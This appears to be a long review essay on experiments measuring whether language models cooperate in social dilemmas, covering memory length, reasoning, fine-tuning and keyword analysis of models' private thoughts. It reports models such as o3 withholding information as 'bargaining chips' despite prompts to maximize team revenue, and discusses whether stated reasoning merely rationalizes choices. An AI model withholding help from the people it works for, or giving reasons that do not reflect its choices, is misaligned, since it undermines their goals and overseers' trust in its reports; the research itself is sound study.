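Defecting in a public goods game earns a player more, so a model can justify defecting with a correct calculation. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed this incentive. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds in an imaginary company, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each copy always had two tasks. Each task required four pieces and earned $10,000 when completed. Copies could ask each other for pieces and send as many as they liked. Sending was free, and the sender kept the piece.

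The prompt told the models to cooperate and maximize the revenue of the whole system. A selfish player would be indifferent to requests for help, while a player following the prompt would answer all of them. If every copy answers all requests, each can request what it needs in one round and submit its tasks in the next. Ten copies with two tasks each can then complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204.

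The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 79% as many tasks as the program. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, and the smaller o3-mini completed 50%. Across the eight models, performance was almost unrelated to general ability as measured by a public ranking (correlation 0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Yadav and colleagues also had each copy record its private thoughts in every round, and searched 8,807 of them for phrases that indicate defection. Their strict measure counts statements about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the copy's own tasks first, but not phrases about waiting for a reply, which may be innocent. The table shows the results next to three measures of performance. The middle columns give completed tasks as a share of the program's total.

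| Model | Thoughts with explicit defection reasoning | Normal game | Requests sent automatically | Change in tasks when sharing earned a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | 17% | 15% | +66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.1% | 39% | 19% | +59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | 46% | 71% | +44 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.3% | 6% | 30% | +2 |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | 50% | 17% | +20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 30% | 86% | +6 |
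| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 79% | 99% | +2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 65% | 91% | −6 |

In its thoughts, o3 wrote as if it were preparing for a negotiation. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and words such as "leverage" and "trade" made up 27 of every 1,000 it wrote, compared with fewer than 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information deliberately, not because it misunderstood the task. But one of their examples suggests that it did misunderstand. In that example, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would still have had the information after sending it.

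The results in the last column are some reason to take these thoughts seriously. Yadav and colleagues ran the game again with a bonus of $1,000 for every piece of information a copy sent. A model that treats information as something to sell should respond to payment, and the three models with the most defection language, o3, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, gained the most tasks. Their gains also ranked in the same order as their defection language. Models that already did well had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 mini, which had the most room, gained almost nothing.

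However, o3 also improved by 83% without payment when the prompt explicitly told copies to request what they need, send what others request and submit finished tasks. It may have bargained because of how it interpreted a vague goal, which a more specific instruction could correct.

The thoughts of o3-mini are harder to reconcile with its results. Yadav and colleagues ran a version in which the system sent all requests automatically, so the copies only had to answer them and submit their tasks. In that version, o3-mini did about as badly as o3 but almost never wrote about withholding information. If it was doing so, its thoughts did not show it.

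But o3-mini may not have withheld much information. Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall in this version to withheld, delayed or altered information, although their detailed results show another cause. The copies of o3-mini answered 76.5% of requests but submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces. Much of the shortfall could therefore come from unfinished work, which a search for defection language would not detect.

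A keyword search also cannot distinguish a plan to gain leverage over a colleague from a plan to leverage existing data. The examples in the prompt placed the private thoughts after the actions, so a model that followed this format wrote its moves before explaining them. Any reasoning that shaped those moves must have happened outside that explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the thoughts may be rationalizations of the choices. As in the public goods experiment, the copies could read their earlier thoughts, so talk of bargaining in one round could encourage more of it in the next.

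### Longer histories, less talk of cooperation

A stronger approach is to change something about the game and see whether the traces and choices change together. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. In the prompt, they gave a 99% chance of another round, told the models to maximize their long-run total, and asked them to reason briefly before choosing.

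In the trust game, no model cooperated more than 15% of the time when it could see no past rounds, and most cooperated much more when they could see two. But Liu and colleagues found that cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In 15 of these, it fell by more than 20 percentage points between 2 and 80 visible rounds. The other three declines, of 3 to 12 points, all came from Mistral 7B.

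The same model's cooperation could be stable in one game but change with the length of the visible history in another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma with any history from 1 to 80 rounds, but in the trust game its cooperation fell from 93% with 2 visible rounds to 7% with 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated almost without exception in three games, but its cooperation in the trust game dropped from 51% to 7%.

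These averages don't show whether the long record itself reduced cooperation, because when both copies have long memories, each also faces a less cooperative partner. Liu and colleagues therefore paired a copy that saw 2 rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the copy with the short memory cooperated 10 to 28 points more in all five models tested, even though it faced the less cooperative partner.

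They counted words in the traces to find out what had changed in the reasoning. One list covered suspicion, with words such as "betray", "risk" and "exploit", and the other covered cooperation, with words such as "trust", "mutual" and "long-term". The table gives the count for each list per 1,000 words.

| Model | Suspicion, 2 rounds visible | Suspicion, 80 rounds visible | Cooperation, 2 rounds visible | Cooperation, 80 rounds visible |
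|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.2 | 10.7 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5 | 12.3 | 30.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.5 | 16.9 | 23.8 | 19.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 9.4 | 16.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.4 | 12.9 | 35.6 | 15.3 |

With more rounds visible, all five models wrote less about cooperation and what they could gain together, while words of suspicion hardly changed and fell slightly in four of them. In the trust game, Gemma with two visible rounds wrote that it would try cooperating to break a run of defections. With 80 visible rounds, it wrote that its partner always defected and that there was no reason to change.

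A related measure divides the number of forward-looking terms by the total number of forward-looking and backward-looking terms. With 80 visible rounds, it averaged 0.50 in the combinations where cooperation held up and 0.34 in the others. But the forward-looking list includes phrases such as "maintain cooperation" and "mutual cooperation", which a cooperating model will naturally use, so the measure partly reflects the choice it is meant to explain.

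The same difficulty affects the word counts. Once two copies are both defecting, they have little cooperation to write about, so the change in vocabulary could result from the change in behavior. Some traces contained no reasoning. In round 500 of one public goods game, GPT-OSS 20B only repeated the result of the previous round, in which all three players had defected, and then defected again.

### Invented cooperation

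Liu and colleagues then kept 80 rounds of the trust game in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table shows how often the models cooperated, depending on how many of the most recent rounds were real.

| Model | 2 real rounds, 78 invented | 10 real, 70 invented | 40 real, 40 invented | All 80 real | Only 2 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
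| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 66% | 32% | 7% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88% | 71% | 12% | 2% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 46% | 11% | 10% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 33% | 29% | 35% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36% | 26% | 13% | 3% | 29% |

The prompts in every column but the last contain 80 rounds, so prompt length cannot explain the collapse. Past defections in the record lowered cooperation, and for most models 40 real rounds were enough to undo most of the recovery.

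The last column, from the main experiment, shows that every model cooperated more when its memory held 78 invented rounds of cooperation and 2 real rounds than when it held only 2 real rounds. Liu and colleagues' title obscures this benefit of a long memory of cooperation. Longer recall was harmful in the original games because the copies had so often failed to cooperate with each other.

Responding to such a record isn't clearly a mistake either. A partner who has cooperated for 78 rounds is more likely to cooperate again than one who has often defected, so a careful player would also distinguish between them. Cooperation fails when two such players each wait for the other to improve, because then neither does.

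Noticing a defection also did not determine whether a model continued to cooperate. Some models that kept cooperating mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their traces. For example, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder often discussed it and then argued for cooperation because of the remaining rounds. A search for words about defection would have flagged these models as readily as those that stopped cooperating.

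### Two remembered rounds in people

Liu and colleagues compare their result with an experiment in which longer memories also reduced cooperation among people. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 university students played 150 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of eight. The payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 were proportional to those in the models' version.

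The software paired the students at random in every round without identifying them. Before each choice, it showed each student what they and their partner had done in their last few rounds together. The researchers varied the number of rounds shown from none to four to control how much each student knew about a partner.

Cooperation fell to about 10% without any history. It was highest, at about 60%, when the students saw two rounds, and significantly lower when they saw four. Ma and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects. They describe the chance that one conditional cooperator cooperates with another by the formula

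(n / L)^(0.097L) × (1 − 0.30^L),

where L is the number of rounds on the screen and n is the number of those in which the partner cooperated. After a perfect record, the chance rises from 0.91 with two rounds to 0.99 with four, because a longer record of cooperation makes students less likely to try a defection. After a record in which the partner cooperated half the time, it falls from 0.80 to 0.76. Past defections weighed more heavily on the students than past cooperation.

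In the trust game, a long record of cooperation made the models more cooperative, and a long record of mixed behavior made them less so. The human evidence covers only four rounds, so it does not show how people would respond to 80, and cooperation ended above 50% when people had any history at all. Liu and colleagues go too far when they cite it as evidence that a very long memory overwhelms people and makes them hold grudges.

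The models also differed from the students in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game both played. Five of the seven models cooperated almost all the time, however many past rounds they could see, from 1 to 80. Only GPT-OSS 20B's cooperation fell sharply over a range similar to the one Ma and colleagues tested, from 92% with two visible rounds to 36% with five.

### Training on forward-looking traces

If forward-looking reasoning helps sustain cooperation, teaching a model to reason that way should make it cooperate more. Liu and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B. They collected reasoning traces that six models had written in the public goods game, and used Llama 3.3 70B to score a sample of 12,000 on how forward-looking and coherent they were and how specifically they referred to the game's history. After discarding low-scoring traces and near-duplicates, they trained Mistral on 1,751 traces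 using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

| Game | 2 rounds visible, before | 2 rounds, after | 80 rounds visible, before | 80 rounds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game (used in training) | 75% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 97% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Trust game | 38% | 92% | 35% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25% | 71% | 17% | 96% |

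Cooperation rose in all four games, including three that did not appear in the training data. Mistral's scores in mathematics, general knowledge and programming barely changed. The results in the traveler's dilemma were less stable than they appear in the table, because 12 to 25% of the runs fell into mutual undercutting with some history lengths.

The researchers selected the traces for their style of reasoning, regardless of the final choice, but 98% of the selected traces ended in cooperation. The training set therefore contained about 35 examples of a model thinking ahead and defecting. Mistral may have learned to think ahead, or it may just have learned to cooperate and to write the kind of text that goes with cooperation.

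Liu and colleagues argue that the transfer to other games makes the second explanation less likely. Their strongest evidence is the traveler's dilemma. The cooperative answer was always A0 in the training traces, but in this game A0 is the lowest and most competitive price and A3 is the cooperative answer. A model that had only memorized the label A0 would have become less cooperative in this game. The other two games are less informative because the published rules label cooperation A0 in both, although the researchers elsewhere call the Prisoner's Dilemma options A and B.

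The traveler's dilemma does not rule out, however, that Mistral learned a broader lesson. It could have learned to choose whatever is best for everyone, which would transfer to any game where it can recognize that option. The training also raised cooperation when only two rounds were visible (by 54 points in the trust game), which a remedy for the effect of long histories would not need to do. The simplest description of the result is that Mistral became much more cooperative in general.

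Two changes to the experiment would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could train a second copy of the model on traces that are equally cooperative but do not look ahead, such as appeals to fairness, and compare the two copies. They could also have the trained model play against a program that always defects. A model that had learned to think ahead would soon stop cooperating, because cooperation gains nothing from such a partner, while one that had only learned to cooperate would continue.

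### What people say to a teammate

People rarely write down their thoughts before a move, but they explain themselves when they have to decide with someone else. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2023), 58 teams of two Ohio State University students played against other teams. Teammates could exchange messages their opponents did not see, and had to agree on each move. The payoffs were 175, 105, 75 and 5, and the continuation probability was 0.9, high enough to make cooperation risk dominant. Another 104 students played the same game alone.

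Most teams began with a plan to defect, mainly because they feared that the other team would. More than half of these later switched to cooperating, usually after long conversations. They reasoned that mutual cooperation would pay more over the whole game, and decided to cooperate for a few rounds in the hope that the other team would follow, which Cooper and Kagel describe as leading by example. One team complained that "this is all so hard without communication".

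Some models give much the same reasons. In a public goods game with two visible rounds, Qwen 2.5 Coder chose to contribute after another player had defected, explaining that this "could signal to Player 3 that cooperation is possible". The models differ from the teams more in how they arrive at the idea, since the teams needed experience of several games to overcome their fear, while many models cooperate from the first round of a game they have never played.

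People's plans were also less complete. Teams seldom planned for every possible move. They planned the first few rounds and improvised when the other team surprised them. GPT-5.2, by contrast, usually announced a rule when it chatted with people before a game.

Inferring strategies from moves alone can miss this improvisation. When Cooper and Kagel applied the standard statistical method to the teams' choices, it gave more weight to tit-for-tat and less to grim trigger than the teams' conversations indicated. Teams that seemed to be copying their opponents were often making separate attempts to get cooperation started. Human coders discovered this by reading long exchanges alongside the moves. Counting words such as "trust" or "defect" in single messages would have missed it.

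In games with a known end, people give reasons for cooperating but also plan to defect. *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games* (Kagel and McGee, 2016) found that teams discussed the gains from cooperating and assumed that their opponents saw them too, but fully expected defection near the end. GPT-5's last-round defections in Pal and colleagues' games are consistent with this reasoning, but GPT-5 gave only its moves, so its reasons are unknown.

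### Changing the trace

People can rationalize too, but Cooper and Kagel have evidence that the conversations affected what the teams did. Teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals and changed their approach less often. When teammates disagreed about whether to change it, they kept it 87% of the time. In a further experiment, students again played in pairs, but one made all the decisions and the other could not comment. These students behaved much like individuals, so the difference came from talking and having to agree, not from merely having a partner.

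In Liu and colleagues' games, cooperation often held up better over long histories of play when the models gave only their moves, without explaining them. Writing out reasons therefore seems to change some choices, but this doesn't show that the stated reasons are the true ones. Any long discussion of past defections might make another defection more likely, whatever conclusion it reaches.

Researchers could learn more by editing the traces. They could stop a model after it writes its reasons but before it chooses, replace the reasons with an equally long argument for the opposite move, and let it continue. If the model switches to the opposite move, the text influences its choice, but if it still makes its usual move, the text probably just described a decision it would have made anyway. Such editing is possible with open-weight models such as those in *The Memory Curse*, but much harder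 with models such as o3, whose developer does not release the reasoning that comes before the visible answer.

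## Whether reasoning at the moment of choice reduces cooperation

Editing a model's stated reasons would show whether they affect its choice. A simpler test is to let the model reason in some games and not in others, keeping everything else the same. If it cooperates less when it reasons, that supports the view that reasoning at the moment of choice reduces cooperation.

Many comparisons between models don't isolate the effect of reasoning. OpenAI's o1 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o does not, but OpenAI also trained them differently, so either difference could explain a gap in cooperation. o1's extra training may have changed which choices it favors even before it reasons. Switching reasoning on and off in a single model keeps the training fixed, but developers train such models to answer in both modes and could teach them different habits in each. Asking an ordinary chat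 model to reason step by step avoids this problem, although the wording of the request can influence the answer.

### Asking GPT-4o to reason in steps

Li and Shirado (2025) made all of these comparisons in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. They first had GPT-4o play a public goods game in which four players each start with 100 points and either contribute them all or keep them. The contributions are doubled and split equally among the four, so a contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200. The prompt set no goal and described future interaction as uncertain, although GPT-4o played only once.

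GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to list five or six reasoning steps before its conclusion, cooperation fell by about 60%. With 15 steps, the cooperation rate was 33%.

Li and Shirado set the number of reasoning steps, but GPT-4o wrote their content. In one trial, it clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, compared them, and ended with a step that they summarize as "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although nobody had told it to be selfish. When Pal and colleagues told GPT-4o to maximize its own points, it stopped cooperating in the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reasoning may have had a similar effect in Li and Shirado's experiment, by leading GPT-4o to adopt a goal that the prompt had not specified.

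The researchers also tried reflection, in which they showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it to reflect on it, consider the outcomes and respond again. This reduced cooperation by 57.7%, to about 40%. It is weaker evidence, because a request to answer again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Nearly all the first answers were cooperative, so almost any changed answer would lower the rate. If reflection had simply made GPT-4o choose at random, about half of its answers would have been cooperative. The result of 40 in 100 is too close to half to rule out random choice, but the 33% after 15 reasoning steps is low enough to rule it out.

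Cooperation was also always Option A, the first on the list. A model that tends to pick the first option would look cooperative, and reasoning might weaken that tendency rather than cooperation itself. Li and Shirado's next experiment helps to separate these explanations because it included a game without lettered options.

### Reasoning models and reasoning switches

The second experiment compared five pairs of models, with 100 trials of each game. In the dictator game, a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none and can't respond. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can give 100 points to the other, who receives double, so the payoffs are 300, 200, 100 and 0. The first three pairs in the table are different models, and each of the last two is a single model with reasoning off and on.

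| Without and with reasoning | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off and on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
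| Qwen3 30B, off and on | 50% → 10% | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

Every figure is lower with reasoning. A preference for the first option can't explain the drop in the dictator game, because the model names a number instead of choosing from listed options. Distrust of the partner can't explain it either, because the partner has no decision to make.

Qwen3 provides the strongest evidence that reasoning itself can reduce cooperation. With no change in its training, it went from always cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma to never cooperating when it reasoned before choosing. But Claude hardly changed when Li and Shirado tested it in the same way. They report its declines in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game as statistically significant, but an exact test, which is better suited to rates so close to 100%, gives p-values of about 0.12 and 0.06. Only Claude's decline in the dictator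 game is clear. The effect of reasoning on cooperation therefore varies between models and must depend partly on how the developer trained them.

DeepSeek-V3, a different kind of exception, shared almost equally in the dictator game but cooperated only 3% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it has no separate reasoning stage. Its training may have made it defect in such games, or it may have reasoned in its reply. Li and Shirado let the models answer in plain text and used GPT-4o to identify the choice when an answer contained more than the option's name, so DeepSeek-V3 could have worked through the payoffs as it answered.

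Li and Shirado suggest that models give spontaneously because training with human feedback rewards considerate answers. They also suggest that reasoning techniques, which come partly from research on games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, may lead models to compete in games where everyone can gain. This is speculative, and it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, yet asking it for reasoning steps was enough to make it defect most of the time.

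### Paying to punish

If reasoning made models purely selfish, they would also stop giving up points to punish others. Li and Shirado tested this in three more games. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers the model part of 100 points, and if the model rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A model that sets a high minimum acceptable offer is willing to lose points to punish a stingy partner. In the other two games, the model could give up 6 points to take 30 from someone who had not returned its generosity (second-party punishment) or had taken points from another player (third-party punishment).

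| Without and with reasoning | Minimum offer accepted | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 10 → 7 points | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 9 → 8 points | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10 → 22 points | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off and on | 20 → 22 points | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
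| Qwen3 30B, off and on | 28 → 21 points | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

Second-party punishment fell in all five pairs, but the other two measures rose in the DeepSeek and Claude pairs. DeepSeek-R1 provides the clearest evidence against explaining the results by greed alone. It never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the public goods game, yet it always gave up points to punish someone who had harmed a third player. A player that cared only about its own earnings would neither cooperate nor punish unless it expected some later benefit.

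### Groups with both kinds of model

In a third experiment, GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, with 100 runs of every possible mix of the two models. The models learned the result of each round but did not know how many rounds there would be.

Groups of four GPT-4o copies earned 3,932 points in total, and groups of four o1 copies earned 740. These totals seem to exclude the 100 points that each player received every round. If so, each contribution adds 100 points to the total, and full cooperation for ten rounds would earn 4,000. The totals then imply that GPT-4o contributed about 98% of the time and o1 about 18%, which agrees with the cooperation rates that Li and Shirado report.

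Groups with more copies of o1 earned less. In any given round, a player who kept the points earned 100 more than one in the same group who contributed them, so o1 at first earned more than GPT-4o in mixed groups. But GPT-4o then contributed less, especially when it was outnumbered, while o1 contributed a little more than it did in groups made up only of o1. In groups with two copies of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%.

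The low earnings of o1's groups follow from its low cooperation rate and the rules of the game. The new finding is that GPT-4o withdrew much of its cooperation in response to its partners, without a separate reasoning stage. Conditional cooperators do the same in mixed groups of people. The experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of training because it compares only GPT-4o with o1.

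### Moves without explanations

Most of Li and Shirado's games had a single round. Liu and colleagues ran the longest games played both with and without reasoning, at up to 500 rounds. They repeated the games with a second prompt, keeping the rules and goal the same but telling the seven models to output only their action.

The table shows average cooperation across the seven models, calculated from their individual results.

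| Game | No past rounds visible: action only | With reasons | One round: action only | With reasons | 80 rounds: action only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 97% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 87% |
| Public goods game | 49% | 14% | 75% | 73% | 56% | 51% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 57% | 31% | 63% | 63% | 57% | 39% |
| Trust game | 3% | 4% | 60% | 51% | 40% | 23% |
| All four games | 52% | 23% | 75% | 72% | 60% | 50% |

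When the models could see no past rounds, asking them for reasons cut average cooperation by more than half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all seven models cooperated less, and Gemma 3 12B's cooperation rate fell from almost 100% to 3%. This matches what Li and Shirado found in single-round games.

Letting the models see one previous round removed most of the difference. One explanation is that reasoning makes models more responsive to incentives. Copies that cannot see earlier rounds cannot reward cooperation or punish defection, so a player gains nothing later by cooperating. Once they can see the previous round, cooperating can benefit the player later. However, the prompt told the models that their partner would see their action in later rounds, and it isn't clear how many worked out that this was untrue when no history was visible.

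With 80 visible rounds, the models again cooperated about 10 points less on average when they gave reasons. For each model, Liu and colleagues emphasize the game in which cooperation fell most.

| Model | Game with the largest fall | Action only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Trust game | 100% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Traveler's dilemma | 85% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Traveler's dilemma | 100% | 35% |
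| Mistral 7B | Public goods game | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Public goods game | 70% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Trust game | 21% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Public goods game | 9% | 4% |

Choosing the worst game for each model makes the effect look larger than it usually was. Llama 3.3 always cooperated in the other three games, whether it gave reasons or not. Giving reasons lowered cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, by more than 10 points in eight of those. It made no difference in seven and raised cooperation in four. Gemma never contributed in the public goods game when it gave only its action, but contributed 53% of the time when it reasoned first.

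Cooperation could also collapse when models did not explain their choices. When GPT-OSS 120B output only its action in the trust game, its cooperation fell from 91% with two visible rounds to 2% with 80. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B's cooperation fell from 97% to 25%. Both declines are close to those seen when the models gave reasons, so a long record of defection can reduce cooperation even when the model does not write about it. But both are reasoning models, and the prompt only told them not to explain themselves, so they may still have reasoned before the visible answer. That would make this comparison less informative for them than for the other five models.

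The published action-only results with three visible rounds look wrong because they resemble the results when models gave reasons. Llama 3.3's action-only cooperation in the trust game was 100% with two or five visible rounds but 61% with three, close to the 51% it reached with reasons. Llama 4 Scout's action-only cooperation in the traveler's dilemma was at most 1% with two or five rounds but 99% with three, compared with 96% with reasons. The three-round runs may have used the reasoning prompt by mistake. The comparisons above use other history lengths.

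### The amount of reasoning

Most of the fall in GPT-4o's cooperation had happened by five or six reasoning steps. If reasoning itself reduced cooperation, we would expect a steadier decline as the number of steps increased. In the public goods game with sanctions, o3-mini contributed slightly more at higher reasoning effort, though its high-effort result comes from a single run.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, varied the reasoning effort of a more recent model, Gemini 3 Flash, in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told the model to maximize its points and gave it a percentage for how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own. They tried every multiple of 10 from 0% to 100%, with ten samples each, at four levels of effort. At the lowest level, the prompt asked only for a decision.

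Similarity can make cooperation attractive to a player who treats their own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2 with probability s and 0 otherwise, an average of 2s. Defecting always earns 1, because the other player then defects too. Cooperating is therefore better when s is above 50%.

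The argument for cooperating with a similar player is controversial. Some philosophers argue that a player should ignore the correlation between the two choices and defect, because the players choose separately and neither choice causes the other. Most of the nine models in the study switched from defecting at low similarity to cooperating at high similarity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, reasoning that both players would see that defection is always better.

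Gemini followed this pattern at every level of effort. The only noticeable change was that its switch from defection to cooperation, which was spread over several levels of similarity at low effort, became abrupt at high effort, as the calculation recommends. More reasoning brought Gemini's choices closer to this calculation, which favors defection at some levels of similarity and cooperation at others, rather than pushing it towards defection in general.

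The models' choices also depended on the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, the threshold fell to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B then almost always cooperated once similarity reached a point between 10% and 30%. But Gemini also cooperated when the prompt said that the similarity score came from random die rolls, which give no information about how another player will choose.

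When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time, and only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. All nine reasoned before choosing and were told to maximize their points. In *CoopEval*, a version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning also defected in nearly all the single games under a similar instruction. Reasoning can hardly reduce cooperation in a model that already defects when it answers directly, so the large drops that Li and Shirado found in models from 2024 and early 2025 may not appear in newer models told to maximize their points.

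### Reasoning about one round or many

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than the amount. The reasoning models that Jung and colleagues tested often considered only the current round. A brief reminder to maximize the total payoff across all rounds increased conditional cooperation in several of them. One of these, Qwen3 8B, then distinguished more sharply between generous and extortionate opponents.

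Since these models reasoned both with and without the reminder, reasoning alone can't explain the difference. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models were able to reciprocate but had been looking only a short way ahead. However, a model can also distinguish between opponents by cooperating less with extortionate ones, so a model that makes this distinction isn't necessarily more cooperative.

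Reminding a model about the long run does not always keep it cooperating. Liu and colleagues' prompts included such a reminder, but Llama 3.3 still almost stopped cooperating in the trust game when it wrote out its reasons and could see 80 rounds of history, which included its past defections. A player who expects its partner to keep defecting has little reason to cooperate, even if it considers the long run.

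Other kinds of thinking before a choice can help players work together. When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move first, it began to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes. That prompt directed GPT-4's attention to its partner, whereas Li and Shirado's list of steps left GPT-4o to decide what to consider.

### Quick and slow decisions in people

In a 2012 paper, "Spontaneous giving and calculated greed", Rand, Greene and Nowak found in experiments that people who had to decide quickly in a public goods game contributed more than people who had to wait and think. They concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish. Li and Shirado, who took their title from this paper, argue that language models show the same pattern.

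The finding that people cooperate less when they deliberate has not held up well. In 2017, 21 laboratories published a registered replication of one of the original experiments, with the methods and analysis fixed in advance. Participants who had to decide within ten seconds contributed slightly less, by 0.4 percentage points, than those who had to wait at least ten seconds.

About two-thirds of the participants under time pressure missed the ten-second deadline. When the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the time limits, as the original analysis did, the quick group contributed about 10 points more than the slow group. But this comparison no longer isolates the effect of time pressure, because people who meet the deadline may differ from those who miss it. For instance, they may find it easier to choose to give.

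Meta-analyses have found mixed evidence that intuition increases cooperation. In 2016, Rand combined 67 studies and found 17% more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition, but only in games where cooperating could bring the player no later benefit. In 2020, Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments and found a much weaker effect, which was no longer detectable when they excluded six experiments that had encouraged people to rely on emotion.

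The evidence for Rand's theory is stronger for some of the models than for people. According to the theory, intuition follows habits that usually pay off, while deliberation adjusts to the situation. Deliberation should then reduce cooperation when cooperating brings no later reward, but not when a partner can reciprocate. Liu and colleagues' models behaved much like this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Giving reasons cut their cooperation from 97% to 43% when they could see no past rounds, but made no difference when they could see one.

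The effects also differ greatly in size. Reasoning lowered Qwen3's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 100 points and GPT-4o's in the public goods game by 63, while time pressure made almost no difference in the replication with people. The manipulations are not equivalent, because people can still think about the payoffs in ten seconds and may think about something else when they have to wait.

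Longer deliberation can lead people to cooperate when their partner can reciprocate. In Cooper and Kagel's experiment, it led many of the teams that had first planned to defect to cooperate instead.

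## How training changes cooperation

Researchers can test the training explanation by comparing versions of one model from successive stages of its training, using the same game and prompt for each.

### Seven families at three stages

After *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues made this comparison in *Coopshift*, using seven families of open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each family has a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, and a version after a further optimisation stage. That stage was direct preference optimisation in four families, reinforcement learning from human feedback in two, and group relative policy optimisation in DeepSeekMath, which specialises in mathematics.

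Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds in seven games:

- a public goods game, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma;
- a donation game, in which each of three players can pay a cost to benefit the other two;
- a common-pool game, in which players take a little or a lot from a shared resource that loses value as they take more;
- a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost;
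- an assurance game, in which a joint project pays off only if enough players join.

The models were told that there was a 99% chance of another round and that they should maximize their long-run points. Models at every training stage, including the base models, had to write a rationale before choosing.

Each version played with either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds visible. The table shows how many percentage points cooperation changed when the models saw 40 rounds instead of 2. The figures are averages over six games. They exclude the traveler's dilemma because its players choose among many prices.

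| Family | Base model | After fine-tuning | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron (base: Qwen3) | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 (base: Llama 3.1) | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr (base: Mistral) | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Average | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

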